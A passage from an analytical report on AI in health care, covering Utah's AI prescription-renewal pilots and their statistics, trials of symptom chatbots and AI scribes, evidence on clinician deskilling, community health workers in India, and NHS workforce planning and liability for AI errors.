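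Press accounts give different numbers. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreed list has nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 renewals with a physician's prior approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes physicians checking a 10% sample in the second stage, whereas the agreement requires them to review every case. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the later accounts may reflect a change.

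The agreement requires Doctronic to measure, among other things, how often the AI approves a renewal and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no targets. The state told its Medical Licensing Board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next stage, which leaves the decision to officials, who have been cautious so far. Doctronic was still in the first stage in August and had received 2,317 requests by the end of September, so the state seems either to treat 250 patients as a minimum or to apply the threshold to each class separately.

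### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements in these results, although the state has since begun an independent review. The AI advised renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to look at those renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician gave an opinion. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 69% of the escalations right and 31% overcautious.

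For every 1,000 requests, the AI advised renewing 720 and escalated 280. The first physician approved 655 of the renewals, the second approved about 43 more, and neither approved the remaining 22. Physicians judged 193 of the escalations right and 87 unnecessary.

The way the 97% figure was calculated favors the AI. Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first physician had doubts, so the second physician could approve a renewal the first had doubted but never reviewed one the first had approved. If both physicians had to approve each renewal, the figure would be at most 91%, and probably lower. The physicians could also already see the AI's recommendation, which created a risk of automation bias.

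The first physician agreed with the AI on 655 renewals and 193 escalations, or 85% of the 1,000 requests. Renewing every request would have matched the physicians' judgment on the same 655 and on the 87 they thought the AI needn't have escalated, or 74%. The AI therefore did better than automatic renewal, but by less than a figure of 97% suggests. In most of the disagreements, the AI was more cautious than the physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed the overcaution and is in no hurry to reduce it.

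A bigger limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The same problem appeared in the Nigerian study, where reviewers working from written notes saw more improvement than doctors who had examined the patients. If the man on lisinopril doesn't know that his kidneys are failing, neither the AI nor the reviewing physician will learn it from his answers.

In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained figures for January to September, and the public radio station KUER published them. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests, and reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If the physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, the 13 flagged renewals are 2.2% of the total, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.2% and 3.7%.

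Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The 72% probably leaves out requests that never reached a decision, for example because the patient asked for a drug that isn't on the list or gave up at the identity check. If so, the service helps less than 72% of the people who try it.

Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. That is encouraging for the AI and the physicians together, but it isn't evidence about the AI alone, because a physician could stop any bad renewal before the pharmacy filled it. The company also has to report only the harm it learns of, and a patient who is hospitalized months after a renewal may never tell the company. Linking the renewals to hospital records would be a better check.

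Benefits remain mostly unmeasured. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had planned most outcome measures for later stages. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Doctronic's main published evidence comes from 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. Those visits concern new complaints, whereas a prescription renewal requires deciding whether an old treatment is still right.

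### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot from news reports after it had started, according to Perrone's (2026) Associated Press report, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal calls for a reassessment, because the dose may need changing, side effects or interactions may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working. Without a reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

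The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), argues mainly that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. Officials also reminded the members that the Board is advisory and that such letters should come out of public meetings. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) notes that the reply did not give the medical reviewers' overall conclusions.

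The reply is a fair defence of the stage the pilot was in, but it is weak for later stages because a physician's review of every case can't be the reason to believe the system will be safe without that review. The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly urged the Board in June to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, and argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself establish their safety.

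The Board's argument also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a careful reassessment, while many patients get a quick approval from a clinician who hasn't looked at their file. How much safety the AI would remove depends on how often clinicians catch problems during ordinary renewals, and the state acknowledges in its own memo that data on how closely they review renewals are limited. To find out at fairly low cost, physicians with full records could re-examine 1,000 ordinary renewals and 1,000 of the AI's, without knowing which were which, and count how many they would have changed.

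Supporters think the greater danger is that patients go without their medicine. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the objections as an established profession's resistance to cheap care. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting a prescription. Those figures imply about 37,500 deaths, but Pavelle includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a $4 renewal does little about the price at the pharmacy. Access to care is a real problem in Utah, where all but five counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. But the state has yet to establish whether the people using the service would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

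The dispute changed the pilot. The state set up a working group with the Board. Its May memo proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and putting conditions on several others. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding and recent surgery, supply 30 days at first and require a physician's visit after about 90 days. The office also wanted Doctronic to remove disclaimers of liability from its terms of service. The State of Utah's undated presentation to the Board, *Healthcare AI*, lists one drug as removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

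### Three more pilots

Utah announced three more clinical pilots on 5 October 2026. It already had an agreement with Legion Health, which uses AI to renew some psychiatric medicines, and there are about 40 further proposals, according to the state's presentation. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

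| Company | What the AI does | Latest status | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 drugs | Open since January; every renewal reviewed first as of August | Before issue, then afterwards, then a 5–10% monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | Starts and renews acne creams and gels | Open since 5 October | Before issue, then afterwards, then a monthly sample of at least 10% |
| August AI | Renews long-term medicines for stable adults | Announced 5 October | Before issue, afterwards in later stages |
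| Expect Fitness | Plans pelvic-floor exercises for women | Announced 5 October | Physical therapists review plans at first |

Unlike Doctronic's pilot, Nolla's lets AI prescribe for patients whom no clinician has diagnosed. The patient scans her face from five angles and fills in her medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight skin treatments, and the prescription carries the name of a clinician who didn't write it. The app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a visit to a dermatologist. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake is less dangerous than it would be with a blood thinner.

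Nolla also met the Medical Licensing Board before approval, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and prescriptions for the next 400 weekly, after the AI has issued them. Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has a numerical pass mark. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, Nolla may move to the next stage only if its prescriptions agree with the reviewing physician's decision at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stop", meaning a patient who must not get the drug.

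### What a pass mark can prove

A published pass mark is better than leaving the decision to officials' discretion, because outsiders can check whether the company met it. How much a pass proves depends on the number of cases tested. If the AI makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after n cases without a dangerous error, which is about 3/n when p is small.

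With 250 patients and no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, which would mean 12,000 errors at a million renewals a year. If there were no errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles, to 2.4% for 250 patients. Reviewers have already flagged 13 of Doctronic's renewals, and the state now has to judge how serious those were. On its status page, it described the early disagreements as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk".

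Nolla's rule about hard stops is less strict than it looks. Its effect depends on how many patients with a hard stop come along, and most people who want an acne cream have none. If five of the first 100 patients have one, and the AI catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. If it catches ten out of ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The state could fix this by testing the software on invented patients, each with a known reason to refuse the drug. If the AI caught all of 300, its miss rate for such cases would almost certainly be below 1%. But this kind of test wouldn't help with a patient who doesn't mention that she is pregnant.

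The result of the 95% rule is also uncertain if the state applies it to 100 patients. A system that would agree with physicians 93% of the time in the long run would pass by chance about three times in ten, and one that would agree 95% of the time would fail nearly four times in ten. The result also depends on which decisions the state counts. Doctronic's AI would pass if the state counted only the cases where the AI advised renewal and accepted a second physician's approval as agreement. If the state counted all decisions and compared them only with the first physician's, the AI would fail, with 85% agreement.

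Once physicians check only a sample, they are much less likely to notice a problem. If the AI makes ten errors in a month, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement also allows, has a 40% chance. If it makes a single error, the chance is only 10% or 5%.

Samples are also slow to show that a system is getting worse, for instance after a software update. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%, a 10% sample would contain about three errors instead of one. Officials who investigate whenever they see three or more would have a little more than a half chance of catching the change in its first month. They would also raise a false alarm in about one month in twelve while the rate was still 1%. A patient with a 30-day supply may finish it before anyone reviews the case.

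Random sampling gives renewals of allergy tablets and blood thinners the same chance of being reviewed. A sensible state would keep reviewing every renewal of the few drugs that can kill, and sample the rest. Utah's proposed conditions on blood thinners would partly do this.

Even perfect agreement with physicians would not show that patients benefit. Two clinicians who renew prescriptions out of habit will agree almost every time, and so will software that copies them. The state's presentation reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This suggests that the AI's decisions are about as good as those of another physician working from the same information, but it doesn't show that either's decisions are right.

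Utah could measure the benefit by offering the service to some patients several months before others, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups. Pharmacy records would show how many days each group went without their drugs, and hospital records would show harm. A fair trial would also count doctor visits, because patients who no longer need a doctor's approval may see the doctor less and have their blood pressure checked less often.

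### People who ask a chatbot about symptoms

Renewing a prescription is a narrow decision, and Doctronic's system guides the patient through it with a set of questions. Most people who consult AI about their health instead type whatever seems relevant to them, and the AI answers based on that.

In a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues tested how well LLMs help people with medical problems. They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three LLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

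The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56% when given the full descriptions. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%, no better than people without them.

So the model had the relevant knowledge, but it was lost in the conversations with participants. Participants often left out important details, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but they didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described nearly the same signs of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

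The doctors in the Pakistani trial also scored lower than GPT-4o alone, but they still gained a great deal from using it. The public gained nothing measurable, so a model's results on complete written cases are a poor guide to how well it will help people who consult it themselves.

Bean and colleagues' participants were pretending to be ill, and a person with a real headache may describe it more fully than someone working from a written scenario. The models tested are also two generations old. Today's models are better at asking for missing information, which could close part of the gap, and a service can be built to require that information, as Doctronic's is. Even with a newer model, users may not act on the reply. A ministry that wants to offer a symptom chatbot should test it on members of the public and measure what they decide to do.

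### Chatbots before the visit and automated clinics

Patients do better with a chatbot when it asks the questions and someone else makes the decisions. Tao and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot in China that interviews patients before they see a specialist and sends the specialist a summary. They randomised 2,069 patients, seen by 111 specialists at two medical centres, to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

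Visits lasted 3.1 minutes on average for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Specialists rated the coordination of care 3.7 on a five-point scale for chatbot users and 1.7 for the others, and patients who used the chatbot found it easier to communicate. Patients who had help from staff with the chatbot did about as well as those who used it alone, so the help seems to have added little.

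A specialist who sees 60 patients a day would save about an hour and a quarter. The trial is good evidence that software can take patients' histories, the part of the consultation where the public in the British trial went wrong. It is weaker evidence about patients' health, because the specialists knew which patients came with a summary, which could have influenced their ratings, and a shorter visit is an improvement only if nothing important went unasked. The specialist still made every decision, so in the terms used here the chatbot was a co-pilot for the specialist and a replacement for whoever would otherwise have taken the history.

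In some of the National Health Service's talking therapy services in England, patients refer themselves by answering a chatbot's questions, and a clinician then uses the answers to assess them. A 2024 study of 28 services and about 129,000 patients found that referrals rose by 15% in services that had introduced the chatbot and by 6% in matched services that hadn't. The increase was larger among people from ethnic minorities, some of whom may prefer to describe their distress to a machine first. Because the chatbot doesn't treat anyone, more referrals help only if there are therapists to see the patients.

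Flok Health, a British company, runs an automated physiotherapy clinic that treats back pain through video appointments in an app. Software chooses what a recorded physiotherapist asks or demonstrates next based on the patient's answers, and human clinicians supervise the service. In 2025, the local health service in Cambridgeshire offered it to people waiting for treatment, and the waiting list for back pain fell by more than half in about 12 weeks.

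That is a large effect on access, but a waiting list can shrink for several reasons. Some people recover while they wait, and back pain in particular often improves without treatment. A trial would have to compare pain and movement after some months among patients of the automated clinic, patients who saw a physiotherapist, and patients who only waited, because many of the clinic's patients would otherwise have waited too.

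Back pain suits automation because exercises are the main treatment, few of them are dangerous, and the patient can report every week whether they help. The risk is that the software misses the rare patient whose pain comes from a fracture, a tumour or a compressed nerve. It has to recognise those patients from their answers and send them to a person, much as Nolla's software has to catch every hard stop. A service would need thousands of patients to know how often its software fails to do this.

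## What each design does to workers' tasks, skills and jobs

Software that renews prescriptions or clears X-rays also changes the daily work of the people who used to do those tasks. For example, the physicians who review Utah's renewals read patients' answers instead of asking the questions. The table shows what tends to change for a worker under each design.

| Design | More of | Less of | New work | Skill with less practice |
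|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Typing during the visit, follow-up questions | Very little | Reading warnings and deciding whether to act | Remembering what to ask |
| Drafting | Reading and correcting | Writing, making the first plan | Spotting errors in fluent text | Making a plan unaided |
| Sorting | Difficult cases | Routine cases | Entering data, explaining the software's results | Recognising what is normal |
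| Acting with later review | Reading records | Seeing patients | Calling patients back | Questioning and examining |
| Acting alone | Hands-on care, counselling | Diagnosing or prescribing | Taking measurements for the software, helping patients it turns away | Making the decision at all |

Ministries buying software can easily overlook the new work it creates. Staff have to count breaths or photograph the retina before the software can assess a patient, and they have to explain to a woman who feels well why it has flagged her for a sputum test. Visits at Penda took longer with the tool in the first study but not in the later trial, so the extra time may not last.

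Sorting also makes the remaining work harder. Suppose a clinical officer sees 60 patients a day, 45 of them routine at five minutes each and 15 difficult at fifteen minutes each. She spends half of her seven and a half hours on each group. If software takes over the routine patients, it removes three-quarters of her patients but only half of her work. The clinic can then fill her day by sending her another 15 difficult patients. She now sees 30 patients instead of 60, but she works just as long and has lost the easy cases that gave her a rest. A manager who judges her by the number of patients will think she has slowed down.

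### What note-taking software saves

The best measurements of workload come from AI note-taking software. It records the consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts a note or letter, which the clinician corrects and approves. This is the drafting design applied to paperwork. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls the software ambient voice technology, and American doctors call it an AI scribe.

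The first randomised trial, reported in Lukac, Turner and colleagues' *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), gave 238 American doctors one of two products or neither for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the comparison group. Doctors with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups used the software in only about three visits out of ten, so the saving in those visits may have been larger. Doctors in both groups also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

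A larger study without randomisation followed more than 1,800 users of AI scribes and 6,770 other clinicians at five American institutions. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation but only 13 minutes less in the electronic record overall, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record. Time spent in the record outside working hours did not differ significantly. Clinicians who used the software in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often.

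Small savings on each patient seldom add up to a shorter day. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that doctors in an emergency department saved 73 seconds per patient. Over a shift of 20 patients that would come to 24 minutes, but in pieces too short for a proper break, and the shift would still end at the same time. The clinician also has to check the AI scribe's draft. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care visits, documentation took up 36% of the visit without a scribe and 11% with one, but visits were not significantly shorter.

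Some of the saving would have happened without the software. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit for users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users. Measuring only users would have suggested that the software saved 30 seconds per visit, but the comparison with non-users reduces that estimate to about 12 seconds.

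Clinicians seem to benefit beyond the minutes saved. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, scores for burnout and workload improved with both products, including the one that saved almost no time. A trial of 66 clinicians in Wisconsin found a 20% reduction in burnout and less work outside working hours, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Clinicians knew whether they had the software, which may have influenced their answers. But listening to a patient without typing is plausibly less tiring, even if it takes as long.

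### Who gets the time

Supporters say the saved time goes to patients. Vin Diwakar of NHS England said the technology allowed clinicians to spend "nearly 25% more of their time interacting with patients", according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows 'transformative' patient benefits*. The figure comes from a London evaluation, Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which observers timed 104 clinicians at five sites, first without the software and then with it. The median share of the visit that clinicians spent talking to, listening to or examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%.

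That is an increase of about 24% in the share. The median visit also fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes, so the time patients received rose by less, roughly 13%, from about 12.9 to 14.6 minutes. The evaluation had no comparison group, so some of the change may have had other causes. The timing also left out work done after the patient had gone, including writing notes by hand and correcting drafts. Clinicians said they could give patients fuller attention. Patients were very satisfied before the software arrived, and their overall satisfaction did not change significantly.

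In one emergency department, staff using AI software saved about 47 minutes a shift on notes and saw 13.4% more patients. Economists then estimated that using the software across England would be worth £658 million a year in extra capacity and £176 million in documentation savings. They assumed that doctors could use 80% of the saved time to see more patients. Digital Health gives the total as £834 million, but that counts the same time twice if doctors see the extra patients in the time they save on notes.

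American clinicians turned much less of their saved time into visits. Over a five-day week, 13 minutes a day comes to 65 minutes. Mass General Brigham reports half an extra visit a week, which would take about ten of those minutes if a visit lasts 20. Outpatient clinics book their patients in advance, while in an emergency department the next patient is already waiting. A national estimate that applied the 80% assumption to booked clinics would probably be far too high.

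Clinicians control only how they spend each visit, while managers decide how many visits to book. A commentary on the American study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, warns that hospitals may waste the benefit if they rely on extra visits to justify the cost. A ministry with long waiting lists may reasonably want the extra visits, since they also help patients. But it can't promise that the same ten minutes will ease staff workloads, allow longer conversations with patients and provide another appointment.

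Hardly anyone has measured where the time goes. *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?* (Peek, Woodward and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier English programme called "releasing time to care", which reached 70% of acute wards from 2008 onwards. Nobody robustly evaluated whether it released any time. An independent evaluation of the current software, described in *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026), will use the records of four NHS trusts to measure documentation time and the number of patients seen. The researchers will also ask up to 36 staff about their experience, but they will not survey patients or check whether the notes are accurate. They expect to publish in February 2027.

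### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. They then did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date.

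In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors were exposed to it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before exposure and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

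The study is observational, and the two periods differed in more than the software. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The results with AI suggest that such differences lowered detection. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the rate before it was introduced, although randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection.

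The figures therefore have two possible explanations. Doctors may have come to rely on the software and searched less well without it. Alternatively, busier lists or different patients may have lowered everyone's detection rate by about six points, with the software raising it by three. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. If they did lose skill, regular unassisted practice wasn't enough to prevent it, so a ministry's plan to keep staff in practice with a few days a month without AI might not work either.

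A comparison group would help separate the two accounts. The trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose would compare people who lose a tool with others who never had it, so changes in patients or workload would affect both groups. The Polish study compared doctors' results with their own earlier ones, so anything else that changed over those months could look like a loss of skill.

Budzyń and colleagues studied experts, who already had the skill they risked losing. A clinical officer who trains with AI from her first day may never acquire that skill, and a before-and-after comparison can't detect this because she has no results from before she used it. Researchers would have to compare her with trainees who learned without the tool. Peek and colleagues raise a related concern that clinicians who no longer write their own notes may get less practice in structuring their thoughts, which could also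 affect training.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey maths practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better during practice than those without GPT-4, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. School maths is very different from clinical work, but the result suggests that trainee health workers should get software that checks their plans before software that drafts them.

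### Evidence of gains

Health workers can also learn from AI. Korom and colleagues reported that in Penda's first study, officers who saw the alerts gradually triggered fewer of them. The officers may have learned to take a fuller history, or just what to type to avoid alerts. A better test of their skills would be to switch the tool off and have a doctor re-examine the patients, as in Kano.

In India, researchers have tried role-play as training for ASHAs. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan who had between 7 and 21 years' experience. Each received a phone call from someone playing a woman with questions about family planning. Most often, the ASHA did not address the woman's worries and, for example, returned to health risks or listed contraceptive methods without explaining them. The ASHAs then briefly tried an LLM chatbot designed for practising such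 conversations.

The session was meant to gather reactions, and nobody measured whether the ASHAs' counselling improved afterwards. The best support for the idea comes from a South African programme without AI, which Sehgal and colleagues describe. For a year, it gave lay HIV counsellors role-play, feedback on recorded conversations and refresher courses, and those who completed it improved their technical skills.

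Several ASHAs suggested playing the chatbot's audio to a woman's relatives or asking it for clinical information, which would turn a training exercise into a source of advice that nobody had tested. India pays ASHAs for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up, and the country has a history of coercive population control. Sehgal and colleagues therefore count an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome, and want the chatbot to give feedback on how well the ASHA listened, not on whether the woman agreed.

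### What ASHAs say about the software

Chatbots on WhatsApp now answer some of the questions that women used to ask ASHAs in person. The developers argue that this frees ASHAs for work that only a person can do. Shweta Raj, an ASHA in Delhi, replied that most of her work needs a human being. "A chatbot cannot notice what goes unsaid," she said in Millennium Post's *Is AI replacing ASHA workers?*. She knows, for example, which household stopped trusting the health service after a difficult delivery.

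An ASHA, a community health worker in India, may learn about a family's problems through routine questions. A woman who asks her about iron tablets during a home visit may go on to mention that her husband doesn't want her to give birth in hospital. If the woman asks a chatbot about the tablets instead, the ASHA may never hear about the husband's objection. An evaluation could test this by comparing villages with and without the chatbot on how many women register their pregnancies early and how many problems the ASHAs report.

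ASHAs earn incentives for particular tasks, and Millennium Post reports that these payments sometimes arrive weeks late. Much of the work of building trust is unpaid, so a chatbot that answers questions may not directly reduce their income, but it could weaken the relationships that lead to paid tasks. A health ministry would also have to decide who gets the incentive if a chatbot persuaded a woman to come to the clinic and the ASHA only recorded the visit. Paying ASHAs for home visits themselves would avoid this problem.

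Other tools give ASHAs help they want. An app from Wadhwani AI estimates a newborn's weight and length from a short video, so ASHAs no longer have to carry scales from house to house. According to the Indian news site Webdunia, the developer says measuring by hand takes 25 to 30 minutes and the app gives a result in 10 to 12 seconds. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the ASHA still has to walk to the house, film the baby and explain the result. Jyotsna Patel, an ASHA in western India, doubted the app at first but now uses it regularly. She says mothers lay out a towel and wait to see whether the baby has gained weight.

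Patel's account appears in Báo Mới's *Khi AI về làng*, a Vietnamese article that draws on CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026). The Vietnamese article also describes a less popular tool that checks a patient's cough for signs of lung disease. Some ASHAs had trouble with the app or the internet connection, and some didn't want people with a suspected infection coughing near their phones. A district tuberculosis official said a large programme might need separate devices. The tool gave the workers a new task and a new risk, and they used their own phones for it.

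Workers elsewhere worry about their standing as well as their workload. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (Peng, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in New Jersey with 16 peer specialists, who help people with mental illness or addiction by drawing on their own experience of it. The specialists were asked about an LLM that would recommend support for their clients, and they feared it would displace the authority this experience gives them and erode their skills over time. These are expectations, not observed effects, but an ASHA whose neighbours trust the phone more than they trust her could lose authority in the same way.

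### Posts cut, posts never created and roles changed

Software that reads scans can reduce the number of radiologists' posts without dismissals if hospitals don't replace radiologists who retire. These losses are harder to notice than dismissals, and harder for a union to fight. Many of Britain's breast radiologists are close to retirement, so the NHS could leave some of their posts empty if software nearly halved the number of readings, as it did in the Swedish trial.

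England's NHS is the clearest case of a public employer that may plan for fewer staff because of AI. Its 2023 workforce plan aimed to increase staff numbers by 60% by 2036/37, according to the House of Commons Library's *NHS pay and pensions*. *Fit for the Future* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025), a new government's ten-year health plan, projects fewer staff by 2035 than the earlier plan did.

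A workforce can be smaller than projected and still grow. The 2023 plan would have led to 160 staff for every 100 at the start. A plan that stopped at 130 would cut no posts and create 30, which is 30 fewer than the 2023 plan would have created. Patients would notice only that waiting times didn't improve.

The government's published case rests mostly on reforms other than AI. The Health Foundation, a British research charity, cites more care outside hospital and a better mix of skills within teams. AI features more in accounts of an unpublished draft obtained by the Financial Times. *NHS to recruit fewer staff but more GPs, leaked plan suggests* (Dean, 2026) reports that under the draft the NHS would recruit fewer people and rely more on AI, while up to 49,000 more general practitioners (GPs) might be needed by 2035. The 2023 plan had projected 4% more fully qualified GPs and 49% more hospital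 consultants, according to Pulse's *Refreshed NHS workforce plan to include 'fewer staff than projected'*, so the draft would change the mix of roles as well as the number of staff.

Anas Nader's *It will take more than an AI tool* cites leaks suggesting that AI would reduce the need for new staff by "hundreds of thousands". The figure is a weak guide to the government's final plan because it relies on reports of a draft, and Nader runs a company that sells staffing software to hospitals. The government had intended to publish the plan in spring 2026, but on 3 December PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026) gave the expected date as the new year.

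Any such plan depends on how much more work each person can do. For 130 people to do the work of 160, each would have to do 23% more. Note-taking software that saves 13 minutes in an eight-hour day frees less than 3% of the day. Image-reading software saves much more time, but only for the few staff who read images. The rest of the increase would have to come from other tools, from reorganising care or from patients needing less of it. The King's Fund, a health think tank, calls lower staff growth a valid political choice but says the government must base it on realistic, evidence-based assumptions about productivity.

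Unions make a similar point more forcefully. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, said after the leak that AI can help doctors but can't replace them. Its workforce lead, Amit Kochhar, called the apparent plan a "massive, dangerous gamble" in a statement carried by the Workers Revolutionary Party's *'More doctors needed, not less'*. Kochhar pointed out that some fully qualified GPs are out of work, so England, like parts of Africa, has unemployed health workers it could hire. The Royal College of Nursing's website reports a call to pause the plan, because it relies on productivity gains "without sufficient evidence or safeguards", and to involve organisations that represent health workers.

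The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a professional body, says that technology must not replace investment in staff and training. Each of these organisations has members who would gain from more posts, which is a reason to check their claims. But the King's Fund, which has no such members, shares their main objection. The membership organisations have made demands but have not yet reached an agreement with the government on what AI may replace. The independent evaluation of note-taking software is due in February 2027, so if ministers publish the workforce plan in January, they will not yet have its results.

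## Who answers for an error

When software takes over part of a health worker's job, responsibility for mistakes also becomes less clear. Suppose the girl with pneumonia had a severe reaction to penicillin a year ago, which the clinic's record mentions. She gets amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and ends up in hospital. Her mother could blame the clinical officer, the clinic or ministry that employs the officer, the company that developed the software, or the regulator that allowed its sale. How much responsibility each should bear depends on the design.

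### One wrong prescription, five designs

In Kenya, India, England and other countries with English-style law, a court asks whether a clinician took the care that a reasonable person in her post would have taken. If she didn't, her employer usually has to pay. When the software only checks prescriptions, the officer has chosen the amoxicillin herself. If it warned her about the allergy and she dismissed the warning, most of the responsibility is hers, though the clinic shares it if it gave her sixty patients and a stream of useless alerts. If the software showed a green tick, she still wrote the prescription, but the developer has to explain why the program missed the allergy when it had the record.

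When the software drafts the plan, it proposes amoxicillin and the officer approves it. Legally, she is in much the same position as if she had written the plan herself, although the mistake began in the software and she had to find it in a plan she hadn't written.

Sorting would produce a different error, in which the software mistakes the girl's illness for a cold and sends her home without an antibiotic. No clinician has treated her, so a court has no clinician's conduct to examine. The ministry answers for choosing the threshold and for not offering a way to return for care, and the developer answers if the software missed more sick children than promised.

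If the software acts with later review, the mother may give the first dose before a doctor opens the file that evening. The doctor can't fairly be held responsible for the prescription, only for whether he notices the allergy and phones her. If he reviews only a sample and her file isn't in it, he isn't responsible for either. When the software acts alone, only the ministry and the developer are left to answer for an error. Courts seldom make regulators pay for approving a product, so a regulator answers mainly to parliament and the press.

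The girl's family would find it hard to win a case against the developer. If the developer said the program would be wrong in 1% of cases, the program can be wrong about 100 of every 10,000 patients and still work as described. The family would have to show that the software was worse than it should have been, and an error by itself doesn't prove that.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

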